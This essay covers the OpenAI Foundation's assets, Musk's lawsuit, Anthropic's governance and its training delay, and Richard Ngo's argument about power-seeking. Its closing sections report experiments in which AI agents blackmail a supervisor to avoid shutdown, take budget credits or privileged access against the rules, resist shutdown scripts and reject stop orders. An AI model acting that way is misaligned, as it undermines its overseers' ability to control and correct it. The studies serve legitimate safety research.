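OpenAI's nonprofit is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, *The New York Times* reported on December 1, 2026, after obtaining the foundation's tax filing for 2025. As quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the filing lists about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025. That is more than the net assets of Harvard or the Gates Foundation. The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations that year.

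This comes to $1 in grants for every $4,000 in assets, but that ratio is misleading as evidence of hoarding. The nonprofit's holding took its present form only at the end of October 2025, so the foundation had about two months to use it. It started the year with $14 million on hand and gave away almost three times that. Shares in a private company are also harder to spend than cash.

The foundation has given more since. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year (Fortune, 2026). By early December it had committed $1 billion within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). At that rate it would commit about $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9% of what it held at the end of 2025.

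A private foundation the size of the OpenAI Foundation would have to distribute about $8 billion a year under the 5% rule. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the rule doesn't apply because the OpenAI Foundation counts as a public charity. A new organization could hardly spend $8 billion well in its first year, so the foundation's current giving is weak evidence of its intentions. It has also announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI, without giving a deadline. Meeting that commitment at $1.5 billion a year would take almost 17 years.

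The company itself has grown enormously. It was worth $850 billion in May 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late*. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November, according to a report that appeared alongside EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. His lawyers argued that the two men had turned the nonprofit into a "shell" by moving its staff and intellectual property into the company, and had abandoned openness and safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

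OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit company himself, that his donations of $38 million came without conditions, and that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

After a three-week trial in May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims, including one against Microsoft (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. The jury answered only questions about the time limit, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the verdict could clear the way for the company to sell shares to the public.

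### Political spending

OpenAI has also sought influence over government. It spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, according to its disclosures. These are small amounts for a company of its size.

OpenAI's leaders have spent much more of their own money. Altman gave $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Federal Election Commission filings show that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Brockman was also an early backer of Leading the Future, a committee that favors light regulation of AI and started with more than $100 million in commitments, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025. These gifts add to the influence of the people who run OpenAI, though we can't simply count them as the company's, because executives have political opinions and interests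 of their own.

### Did the money serve the mission?

One interpretation is that OpenAI gathered resources because it needed them for its mission. OpenAI was right that the most capable AI would take far more computing than donations could buy. The nonprofit still has legal control, and its foundation can now pay for work that the founders could not have afforded in 2015. Altman (2026) still gives this kind of reason in *Our principles*, writing that OpenAI buys "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" because it believes in a future of universal prosperity.

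OpenAI's need for money has had no obvious limit. The founders first planned to raise $100 million. In 2019 they estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion by 2023, and the following year OpenAI needed more than it had imagined. The rising estimates could reflect honest discoveries about a new technology, but an organization that valued growth for its own sake would also keep finding that its mission cost more.

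The best evidence for the first interpretation would be OpenAI giving up money or its lead for the sake of the mission. Its promise to help a safer rival would have been a good test. Altman's 2026 principles omit that promise (Euronews, 2026), though he expects to work with other developers at times to solve safety problems "before proceeding further." A stronger example would be the foundation blocking a profitable release because it was unsafe, particularly if the company's staff and investors accepted the decision.

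Another interpretation is that the mission gradually gave way to commercial interests. OpenAI gave up its freedom from financial returns, then its plan to avoid products, and then its caps on profit. It dropped each limit when that limit made raising money harder. The mission's wording changed too. Willison has traced it through OpenAI's tax filings, and the 2016 version still included the phrase about being unconstrained by financial return. Berlan would probably count the loss of that phrase as a substantive change. In 2024 OpenAI also wrote that it had come to see its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system." Such a mission has no end point, so OpenAI will always need money to pursue it.

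Each of these changes might still have been necessary to raise the capital that the mission required. The proposal to end the nonprofit's oversight is harder to defend in this way, because OpenAI kept that oversight and investors still wanted to buy. If 26% of the company was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, the whole company was worth about $540 billion. Less than five months later, it was worth $850 billion. The nonprofit therefore doesn't seem to have needed to give up control for OpenAI to raise the capital. But investors may have accepted the nonprofit's control because they agreed with Weissman that it meant little.

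Or perhaps competition left OpenAI no choice. According to The Decoder (2026), its lawyers argued at the trial that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. If other companies were going to build AGI anyway, a small lab funded by donations would have had little influence over how they did it. Several such labs may have existed that few people remember, in which case OpenAI's prominence is partly a selection effect.

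But OpenAI helped create the competition it faced. In 2024 it wrote that there was vibrant competition "in part due to our progress," and offered this as a sign of its good influence. The Charter also shows that its leaders had foreseen a race and had thought of a response other than developing AI faster.

We could test this explanation by checking whether OpenAI supports rules that would slow all developers equally. An organization that is racing only because its rivals are should welcome such rules, since it could be more careful without falling behind. Brockman's support for Leading the Future is evidence against this explanation, but he may think that the proposed rules are bad or that foreign developers would ignore them. We could also compare OpenAI with other labs. If Anthropic, which was a public benefit corporation from early on and never had a nonprofit parent, made similar choices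 under the same pressure, we should attribute more of OpenAI's behavior to competition and less to its leaders.

Whether the foundation sells its shares may be a further test. To pay for its $25 billion commitment, it would have to sell about 15% of what it held at the end of 2025, unless the company paid dividends or gave it cash. It could probably sell some without losing control, because its right to appoint directors is separate from its shares. A foundation that wanted wealth for its mission would start selling once it had found enough good projects to fund, while one that had come to identify with the company would find reasons not to. It could always say, perhaps correctly, that the shares would be worth more later.

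## Anthropic and the movement for AI safety

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, has faced the same rising costs as OpenAI but never had a nonprofit parent. Its founders belong to the AI safety movement, which has worried for years about AI systems gathering power as a means to other goals. Hospital managers who buy competitors have probably never heard of this argument, known as instrumental convergence, but many people in the movement know it well and have still concluded that they need money and influence to do any good.

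### Why a safety company builds frontier models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worked on the risks of AI for several years before he co-founded the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he nevertheless builds frontier models, the most capable models of their time. He argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers build it, and isn't a fixed probability. Many groups can now build powerful AI, so how they build it matters a great deal.

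A careful company can make its own models safer, and Amodei thinks it can also change what its rivals do. Rivals can copy the safety methods it publishes, and they compete with it for staff. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He calls the process a "Race to the Top."

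The argument then requires power, because Amodei believes a leading company has more influence over what others do. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is behind can still have some of this influence.

OpenAI's Charter made a similar argument for being at the cutting edge. But Amodei puts more weight on what other companies do, like the hospital in the earlier example that aims to help every patient in town, not only its own. A company with that goal should welcome a rival that adopts its methods and overtakes it.

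In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley imagines that fast AI development has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it and 60% if someone else does. If taking part gives Anthropic an even chance of being the developer that matters, the chance of a good outcome is 70%, compared with 60% if it stays out.

But Anthropic's presence may also make everyone hurry. Taking part still helps if the extra competition lowers both of Dearnaley's figures by 5 percentage points, to an average of 65%, but it does more harm than good if the drop is 15 points, to an average of 55%. Nobody can measure either effect well, and the founders may overestimate how much safer AI is in their own hands.

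### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must also consider the people its conduct materially affects. This status gives directors legal protection if they put safety ahead of profit, but a board that cared mostly about profit could probably weigh the two very differently.

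Anthropic therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the directors and their own successors. The company's page, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes it as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. In October 2026 it had four trustees, including its chair, Neil Shah, who works on global health, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

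| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% of votes on general matters, enough to elect the other three directors |
| Employees other than the founders | A few matters, including some disputes over one of the trust's directors |
| Other shareholders with voting shares | The remaining 49.9% of general votes |

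The employees' vote could matter a great deal. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that one of the trust's four directors has a special status. If the trust nominates that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees decide. So the trust freely chooses three directors, the founders choose three, and in a serious dispute the staff could settle who fills the seventh seat. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

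Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. In 2023, OpenAI employees helped reverse a board decision by threatening the company's business. Anthropic's employees have a formal way to resist.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the company's certificate of incorporation a few weeks before the filing and found only one other way to change or abolish the trust, which was to convert its special share into an ordinary one. That needed the trust's own consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But the trust also has its own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warns that stockholders can apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could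 do anything they disliked.

The trust has some advantages over the OpenAI Foundation as a check on the company. Its share carries no right to profits, so stopping a product would cost it nothing, whereas the foundation would lose billions of dollars. But its main powers are to choose directors and give advice. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust has also been slow to use the powers it has. loops points out that one of its four seats on the board had been empty since May, which left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could generally break a tie.

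The founders have become harder to replace. Before the share sale, investors with preferred shares elected one director, but now the founders' votes can decide that seat too. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic's leaders had never held extra votes before, and that the aim was to insulate them from outside shareholders. In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission."

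The founders' special voting share looks like an example of what Bostrom called goal-content integrity, since investors who cared only about profit might otherwise change the company's purpose. But founders who simply liked being in charge would want it too. The share gives them no extra money, which is slight evidence against greed as a motive but isn't evidence for or against a love of control. Anthropic has at least planned for the founders' departure. Once most of them have gone, their special votes will end and the trust will have the largest say.

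### Thirteen years of revenue in commitments

Anthropic has grown even faster than OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic mostly blamed the high price of short-term computing.

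By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. But it has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so the unspent money is weaker evidence of hoarding than it would be in a university. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The $146.6 billion it could draw on at the end of September, including a line of credit, would cover about a sixth of them.

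The commitments make business sense because long-term computing costs less than short-term computing, but they make it harder for Anthropic to change course. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely. Stopping would probably ruin the company unless it could cancel or resell most of the capacity it has promised to buy. In gathering resources to gain influence over how AI develops, Anthropic has given up some of its freedom to stop.

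The filing also ties Anthropic's success to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to improve AI, which worries many of the company's critics. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can do this. Amodei wants to prevent the full version, in which models build their successors without human involvement, but the business still depends on a partial version.

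Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes Anthropic's plan to put 5% of its shares into a fund. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the sale, the fund would be worth $75 billion, about what the Gates Foundation had in 2025. The fund could give the money to nonprofits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways. The second option is so broad that we can learn little from the plan until the fund starts spending. Anthropic's program to match employees' donations is more definite, and accounted for about $2 billion of its third-quarter costs.

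### What restraint has cost

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

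A third measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

How much these steps tell us about Anthropic's motives depends on how much it is giving up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group's model suggests the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

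The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Both men could be right, because a company that sells its next model six weeks late may lose customers to rivals even if its research hardly slows down. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, so we should judge it partly by whether they improve. The delay may also hurt Anthropic less than usual, because OpenAI had slowed down that autumn over its own safety problems, as Dearnaley notes.

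The 14-day wait may matter more. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept up the wait while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Both estimates are medians of wide ranges, and Anthropic has promised the wait only as an experiment.

Outsiders also can't easily check that a delay is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be such a scandal that an employee would probably expose it. That seems plausible if the company lied outright, but less so if the delay just happened to suit its training schedule.

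Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead many times for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decision. Still, the training delay went further than he had expected in October, when he took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

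### Asking for rules

Anthropic has been more willing than OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to support rules that would slow every developer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block dangerous models. The law would also make every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further.

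Anthropic has also spent money on politics. It reported $720,000 of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $280,000 in 2023. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes Leading the Future, the committee that Brockman backed.

A skeptic could reply that regulation suits large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors that a startup can't. That objection is reasonable for paperwork but weaker for the waiting period, which would most restrict whichever company was ahead. If Anthropic really wants that rule, its growth is easier to explain as a response to competition. But Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had worked at OpenAI, helped create that competition, as OpenAI's leaders did. The two companies' similar choices may therefore come partly from shared ideas, so they aren't quite independent evidence of what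 competition does.

### Whether careful people should leave

Some people who share Anthropic's fears about AI think it shouldn't be developing frontier models at all. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published his advice to employees of Anthropic and other frontier AI companies, titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so that it can lead a race towards good safety practices, and that its example encourages other companies to join both races. If he is right that even the best safety practices are inadequate, the second race doesn't justify the first. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can set an example from second place.

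Lifland's group would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If that failed, it would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

Amodei responds that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would have to wait for its benefits, and he believes developers can make it safe. Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small," whereas Lifland's group expects this to take many years of slower development, longer than America's lead over China would allow.

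Employees also have to ask who would replace them. Leaving would make a company's models more dangerous if it could easily hire someone just as good but less careful, and would slow the company down if it couldn't. Amodei's story about recruits suggests that companies pay close attention to why people choose an employer. He tells the story as a reason to join Anthropic, but companies might learn just as much from the reasons people give for quitting.

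### Ngo's argument

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking." He means that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, giving preference in hiring and grants to people who worry about AI, withholding research or models, and recruiting students.

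The definition deliberately excludes motives. Ngo doesn't accuse anyone of selfishness, and says that nobody can get anything done without seeking some power. But outsiders have trouble telling who is sincere and who is ambitious, here as in hospitals and foundations, because sincere and ambitious people often do the same things.

Ngo thinks the AI safety community seeks power more than most other advocacy groups, for three reasons:

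- It cares more about consequences and effectiveness. People who start from the outcome they want and reason backwards will soon notice that power would help, while people who live by moral rules or try to cultivate virtues may find the pursuit of power distasteful.
- It feels more urgency and responsibility. Many of its members expect the rest of the world to act too late, so they think that somebody needs a central plan.
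- It concentrates on elites who have similar motivations. Ngo puts this down to the movement's youth, the abstractness of the risks, and the kind of people who founded it.

The first reason is close to instrumental convergence, but it ties power-seeking to how an organization makes decisions. If Ngo is right, the tendency should be strongest in organizations that plan backwards from a goal, and weaker in those that follow rules or habits. Instrumental convergence would then be a poor guide to the behavior of a foundation that pays out 5% a year because the law requires it. However, Ngo doesn't measure how much power different movements seek, so his comparison is an insider's impression.

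Ngo then argues that people resist anyone who seems to be gaining power. His examples are public criticism of labs that don't release their models and of billionaires' philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism, disputes about whose values AI will have, and a movement for faster, open AI development. Good arguments don't necessarily help, because people often judge a proposal by who would gain power from it. He thinks this is sensible, since so many arguments are excuses for getting power.

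This limits how useful power is. Suppose a campaign group gains 10 units of influence from a new alliance, but its opponents organize in response and take away 12. The group would have done better without the alliance. An agent that understood this would seek less power, or seek it less visibly.

Ngo expects these struggles to grow as more people realize how much control over AI is worth, and as people skilled at winning them join in. He recommends work that the public will see as legitimate, such as informing people and preventing anyone from concentrating power. He also suggests caring more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI. He warns against feeling obliged to "ensure" that everything goes well, since this leads people to try to control others. If that causes a backlash, they may become more worried and seek even more control.

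### Replies to Ngo

One commenter objected that Ngo's definition covers too much. In the commenter's example, Alice goes to networking events because she wants a job in housing policy. She is increasing her influence, but most people would find it odd to call this power-seeking, and nobody would organize against her. Ngo answered that one event isn't enough to count, just as one grain of sand doesn't make a heap, but that Alice would be seeking power if she took every chance to pitch herself to the most powerful people she could find.

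Ngo's answer works, but it makes his claim one of degree, which again requires comparing AI safety with other movements. The commenter also suspected him of switching between a bold claim, that all gains in influence provoke resistance, and a modest one, that some methods have social drawbacks. Ngo rejected the modest version, saying that his claim was about the outcome of gaining power, whatever the method, and that he wasn't calling power-seeking bad overall.

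Other commenters denied that AI safety is a single community. One, whose organization runs projects for people interested in AI risk, said he had tried for most of his career to build neutral institutions that help others make better decisions. He avoided plans that began with him and his friends gaining power, because he expected such plans to waste most of their resources on fighting people with similar plans. He had also tried to get parts of the wider movement to shut down.

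Ngo agreed that this organization was among the least power-seeking in the field, but thought that insiders exaggerate the differences between groups, which can look as alike to outsiders as Episcopalians and Baptists do to an atheist. He suggested asking how fiercely the groups fight each other and how many policies they all support, which seems a fair test of whether they share power. But the exchange also shows that people with much the same final goal can disagree about whether to seek power at all. This counts against the strong claim that nearly everyone with such a goal will seek power.

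Another reader accepted Ngo's description and drew the opposite lesson, that the movement should get better at winning power struggles. He admitted that this would be uncooperative.

### Has the backlash come?

Opposition has grown since 2024. In 2025, some politicians tried to stop American states from regulating AI without passing any federal rules in their place. That October David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a post that defends Amodei, calls such suspicions the "familiar critique" he faces whenever he writes about danger. This is close to what Ngo predicted, since critics are judging the warnings by who would benefit from them.

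But his theory can't explain all of the opposition. Companies and investors who stand to lose money from regulation would fight it whoever proposed it. A later review of Ngo's post argues that, without major electoral reform, almost any issue that becomes prominent in American politics will also become polarized. If so, the movement could have behaved much more modestly and still faced much the same opposition.

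Ngo's more hopeful prediction, that growing capabilities would bring the movement new allies, has also held up well. By November 2026, Lotz could describe more warnings from executives, researchers and the public, and more calls for new restrictions. The White House has backed steps similar to Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside AI companies. These allies seem to have come mainly because AI became more capable, though years of campaigning may have prepared them to listen.

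Anthropic has followed Ngo's advice about legitimacy only in part. It has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, which makes it easier to check what the company does. But it kept the terms of its trust largely private until shortly before it sold shares to the public. On the first day of trading, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, was still asking who could say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's mission.

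## AI agents given harmless goals

People in the AI safety movement predicted that AI systems would seek power long before anyone could test the prediction properly. Researchers can now give an AI agent a harmless goal and watch what it does. (An agent here is a language model with tools, such as a command line, that works through a task in many steps without a person approving each one.)

These experiments avoid some of the problems of studying organizations. We had to infer a hospital's goal from years of decisions, whereas an agent's goal is written in its instructions, although it may have picked up others in training. Researchers can also repeat the same job hundreds of times and change one sentence to see the effect. But most of the jobs are short, and an agent may suspect that they have no real consequences.

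The evidence that AI systems seek power used to be thin. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong theoretical arguments that they would, but no public examples of systems doing so against their designers' wishes. Some language models had given answers that suggested a willingness to pursue resources or protect their goals. Hadshar noted that they might just be repeating the kind of text they were trained on, and that AI systems might not yet be goal-directed enough to seek power.

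### Fictional scenarios

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails about a supervisor who planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

This looks like self-preservation, but the model may simply have been continuing a story. It had learned from a great deal of human fiction, and the scenario resembles the start of a thriller, in which the model learns of a threat and finds a way to fight it in the same inbox. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *Instrumental Choices* that models in these experiments behaved differently depending on whether they had reason to suspect a test. They also cite Hopman and colleagues, who found low rates of scheming in more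 realistic scenarios, though the rates were very sensitive to prompts that encouraged the agent to act independently.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by He and colleagues, introduced 76 tasks that check whether a model's answers include reasoning about things like avoiding shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behavior. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave these tasks to a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. In the last stage of training, the model earns rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. If pursuing a goal more effectively leads to power-seeking, such reasoning should become more common as training proceeds.

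The share of answers with such reasoning rose from 25% after the model's first round of fine-tuning to 46% early in the last stage, then fell to 12% by the end. In a larger version of the model, it was 36% after the first round and 22% at the end.

These figures are rough. With only 76 tasks, the final 12% could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. Two AI judges agreed on only 69% of the answers on average, and on 55% near the peak. The test measures what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do.

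### An ordinary job with a shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid fictional scenarios and instructions that tempted the models. They gave ten models seven ordinary office and computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could scale the service down and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other jobs, the shortcut was to use a more privileged account than the assigned one, or to interfere with a control that would shut down the agent's machine. The instructions never mentioned the shortcut, so the agent had to find it.

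Each model did each job three times under each of eight conditions. A program then checked the computer's state to see whether the agent had used the shortcut. After two corrections by hand, the count was 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

Gemini 3 Flash used the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, the highest rates among the ten models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never used it, and the other six each used it in 6.5% of runs or fewer.

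The conditions mattered just as much:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 (1.9%) |
| Same, but with monitoring | 6 (2.9%) |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| Success is critical, with existential framing as well | 3 (1.4%) |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 (6.7%) |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
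| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure can't finish the job | 37 (17.6%) |

The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is the most informative for instrumental convergence. When agents had permission, they used the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the job and once when it didn't. An agent that valued resources or control for their own sake would have used it in both cases. Such clear evidence is hard to get for hospitals, because researchers can't make a hospital's market power useless and then observe whether the hospital still seeks it.

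The overall rate of 5.1% slightly overstates misconduct, because the agent had permission in 18 of the 86 cases. Even when the official procedure was blocked, agents did not take the shortcut in more than 80% of runs. Thorstad similarly wants his salary but wouldn't rob a bank to get it. When GPT-5.5 was 500 credits short, it reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later.

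The agents that broke the rules don't seem to have been especially determined to do so. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with a blocked procedure. Either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report being stuck reduced this to 4 of 18. But ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 suspected cases and confirmed a deliberate-looking shortcut in 83. In 69 of those, the agent had opened a document containing the relevant rules before acting.

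The objection that the agent was role-playing is weaker here than in the blackmail scenario. The agent showed clear signs of suspecting a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, and it used the shortcut in one of those 11. A model might, however, have suspicions that it doesn't write down.

### More access than the job needs

In the previous experiment, agents had to break a rule to get something useful. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (*SysAdmin*, 2026) tested whether agents would take more than they needed while doing routine work. They put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and gave them ten tasks in a row, such as finding and stopping the program that used the most processing power. An agent counted as power-seeking if it gathered resources, avoided oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task required.

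An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 completed tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of those flags. The corrected rate was 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% for GPT-5.2, 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and below 1% for the other four models. As a control, Azarm and colleagues explicitly told one model to expand its privileges and keep running. The judge flagged all 40 control runs, so it could detect at least blatant power-seeking.

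Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is partly due to confusion. The agents could see the names of later tasks, and this model often started on them early, making up requirements it hadn't received. This expanded its role, but it resembled overeagerness more than scheming.

Azarm and colleagues also varied the instructions. In some runs, they warned the agent that they would terminate it if it passed less than 70% of the tests. If agents sought power to survive, the warning should have made them seek it more often, but the uncorrected rate was 1% with the warning alone and 2% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat, but in an acceptable way, by going back to fix tasks it had failed. It openly wrote that it was doing this to get above 70%.

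Power-seeking was more common when the work was hard. The rate was 8.7% on tasks that took an agent 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0% on those that took five or fewer. Hallucination may account for some of this difference, but the pattern resembles the earlier finding that agents use shortcuts mostly when the official procedure fails. Even the longer tasks were short, and Azarm and colleagues think that instrumental convergence might need days or weeks to emerge.

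### Orders to stop

Self-preservation is the convergent means that researchers have tested most directly. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, in which 13 leading models had to solve a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

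These rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the models were instructed to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

The models may have misunderstood what the researchers wanted. They had instructions to finish the problems and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt the work. When a team at Google DeepMind told three leading models that they only had to keep requesting problems to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team said it would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system, which should have alarmed a model that wanted to survive.

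Agents may also treat an order as fake. In Azarm and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of emergency orders to abandon a task, even though the orders contained the right security code. It treated the rejected orders as coming from somebody who had stolen the code and was impersonating the operator.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents a way to check whether an order to stop came from their operator. They inserted a stop order into records of agents partway through software tasks and looked at what seven newer models did next. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the order's digital signature. They tested each model with six different orders at ten points in each of 150 tasks or recorded sessions, which made 63,000 tests.

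With the signature check, agents disobeyed in 0.8% of tests based on fixing software bugs, 3.6% of those based on command-line tasks, and 1.4% of those based on real developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which agents couldn't check the order. The results for the command-line tasks were:

| Model | Disobeyed, with signature check | Disobeyed, without it |
|---|---|---|
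| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% |

Fable 5 shows how misleading a simple test can be. Without the signature check, it would seem to have a fairly strong tendency to resist shutdown. With the check, it almost always stopped, so it was probably being careful about whose orders it followed. Such caution is reasonable because orders can be faked. When Biyani and colleagues planted fake orders, Fable 5 stopped for only 1 of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. But caution may not be the whole explanation, because most of the agents that disobeyed without the check kept working and never refused or asked for a delay.

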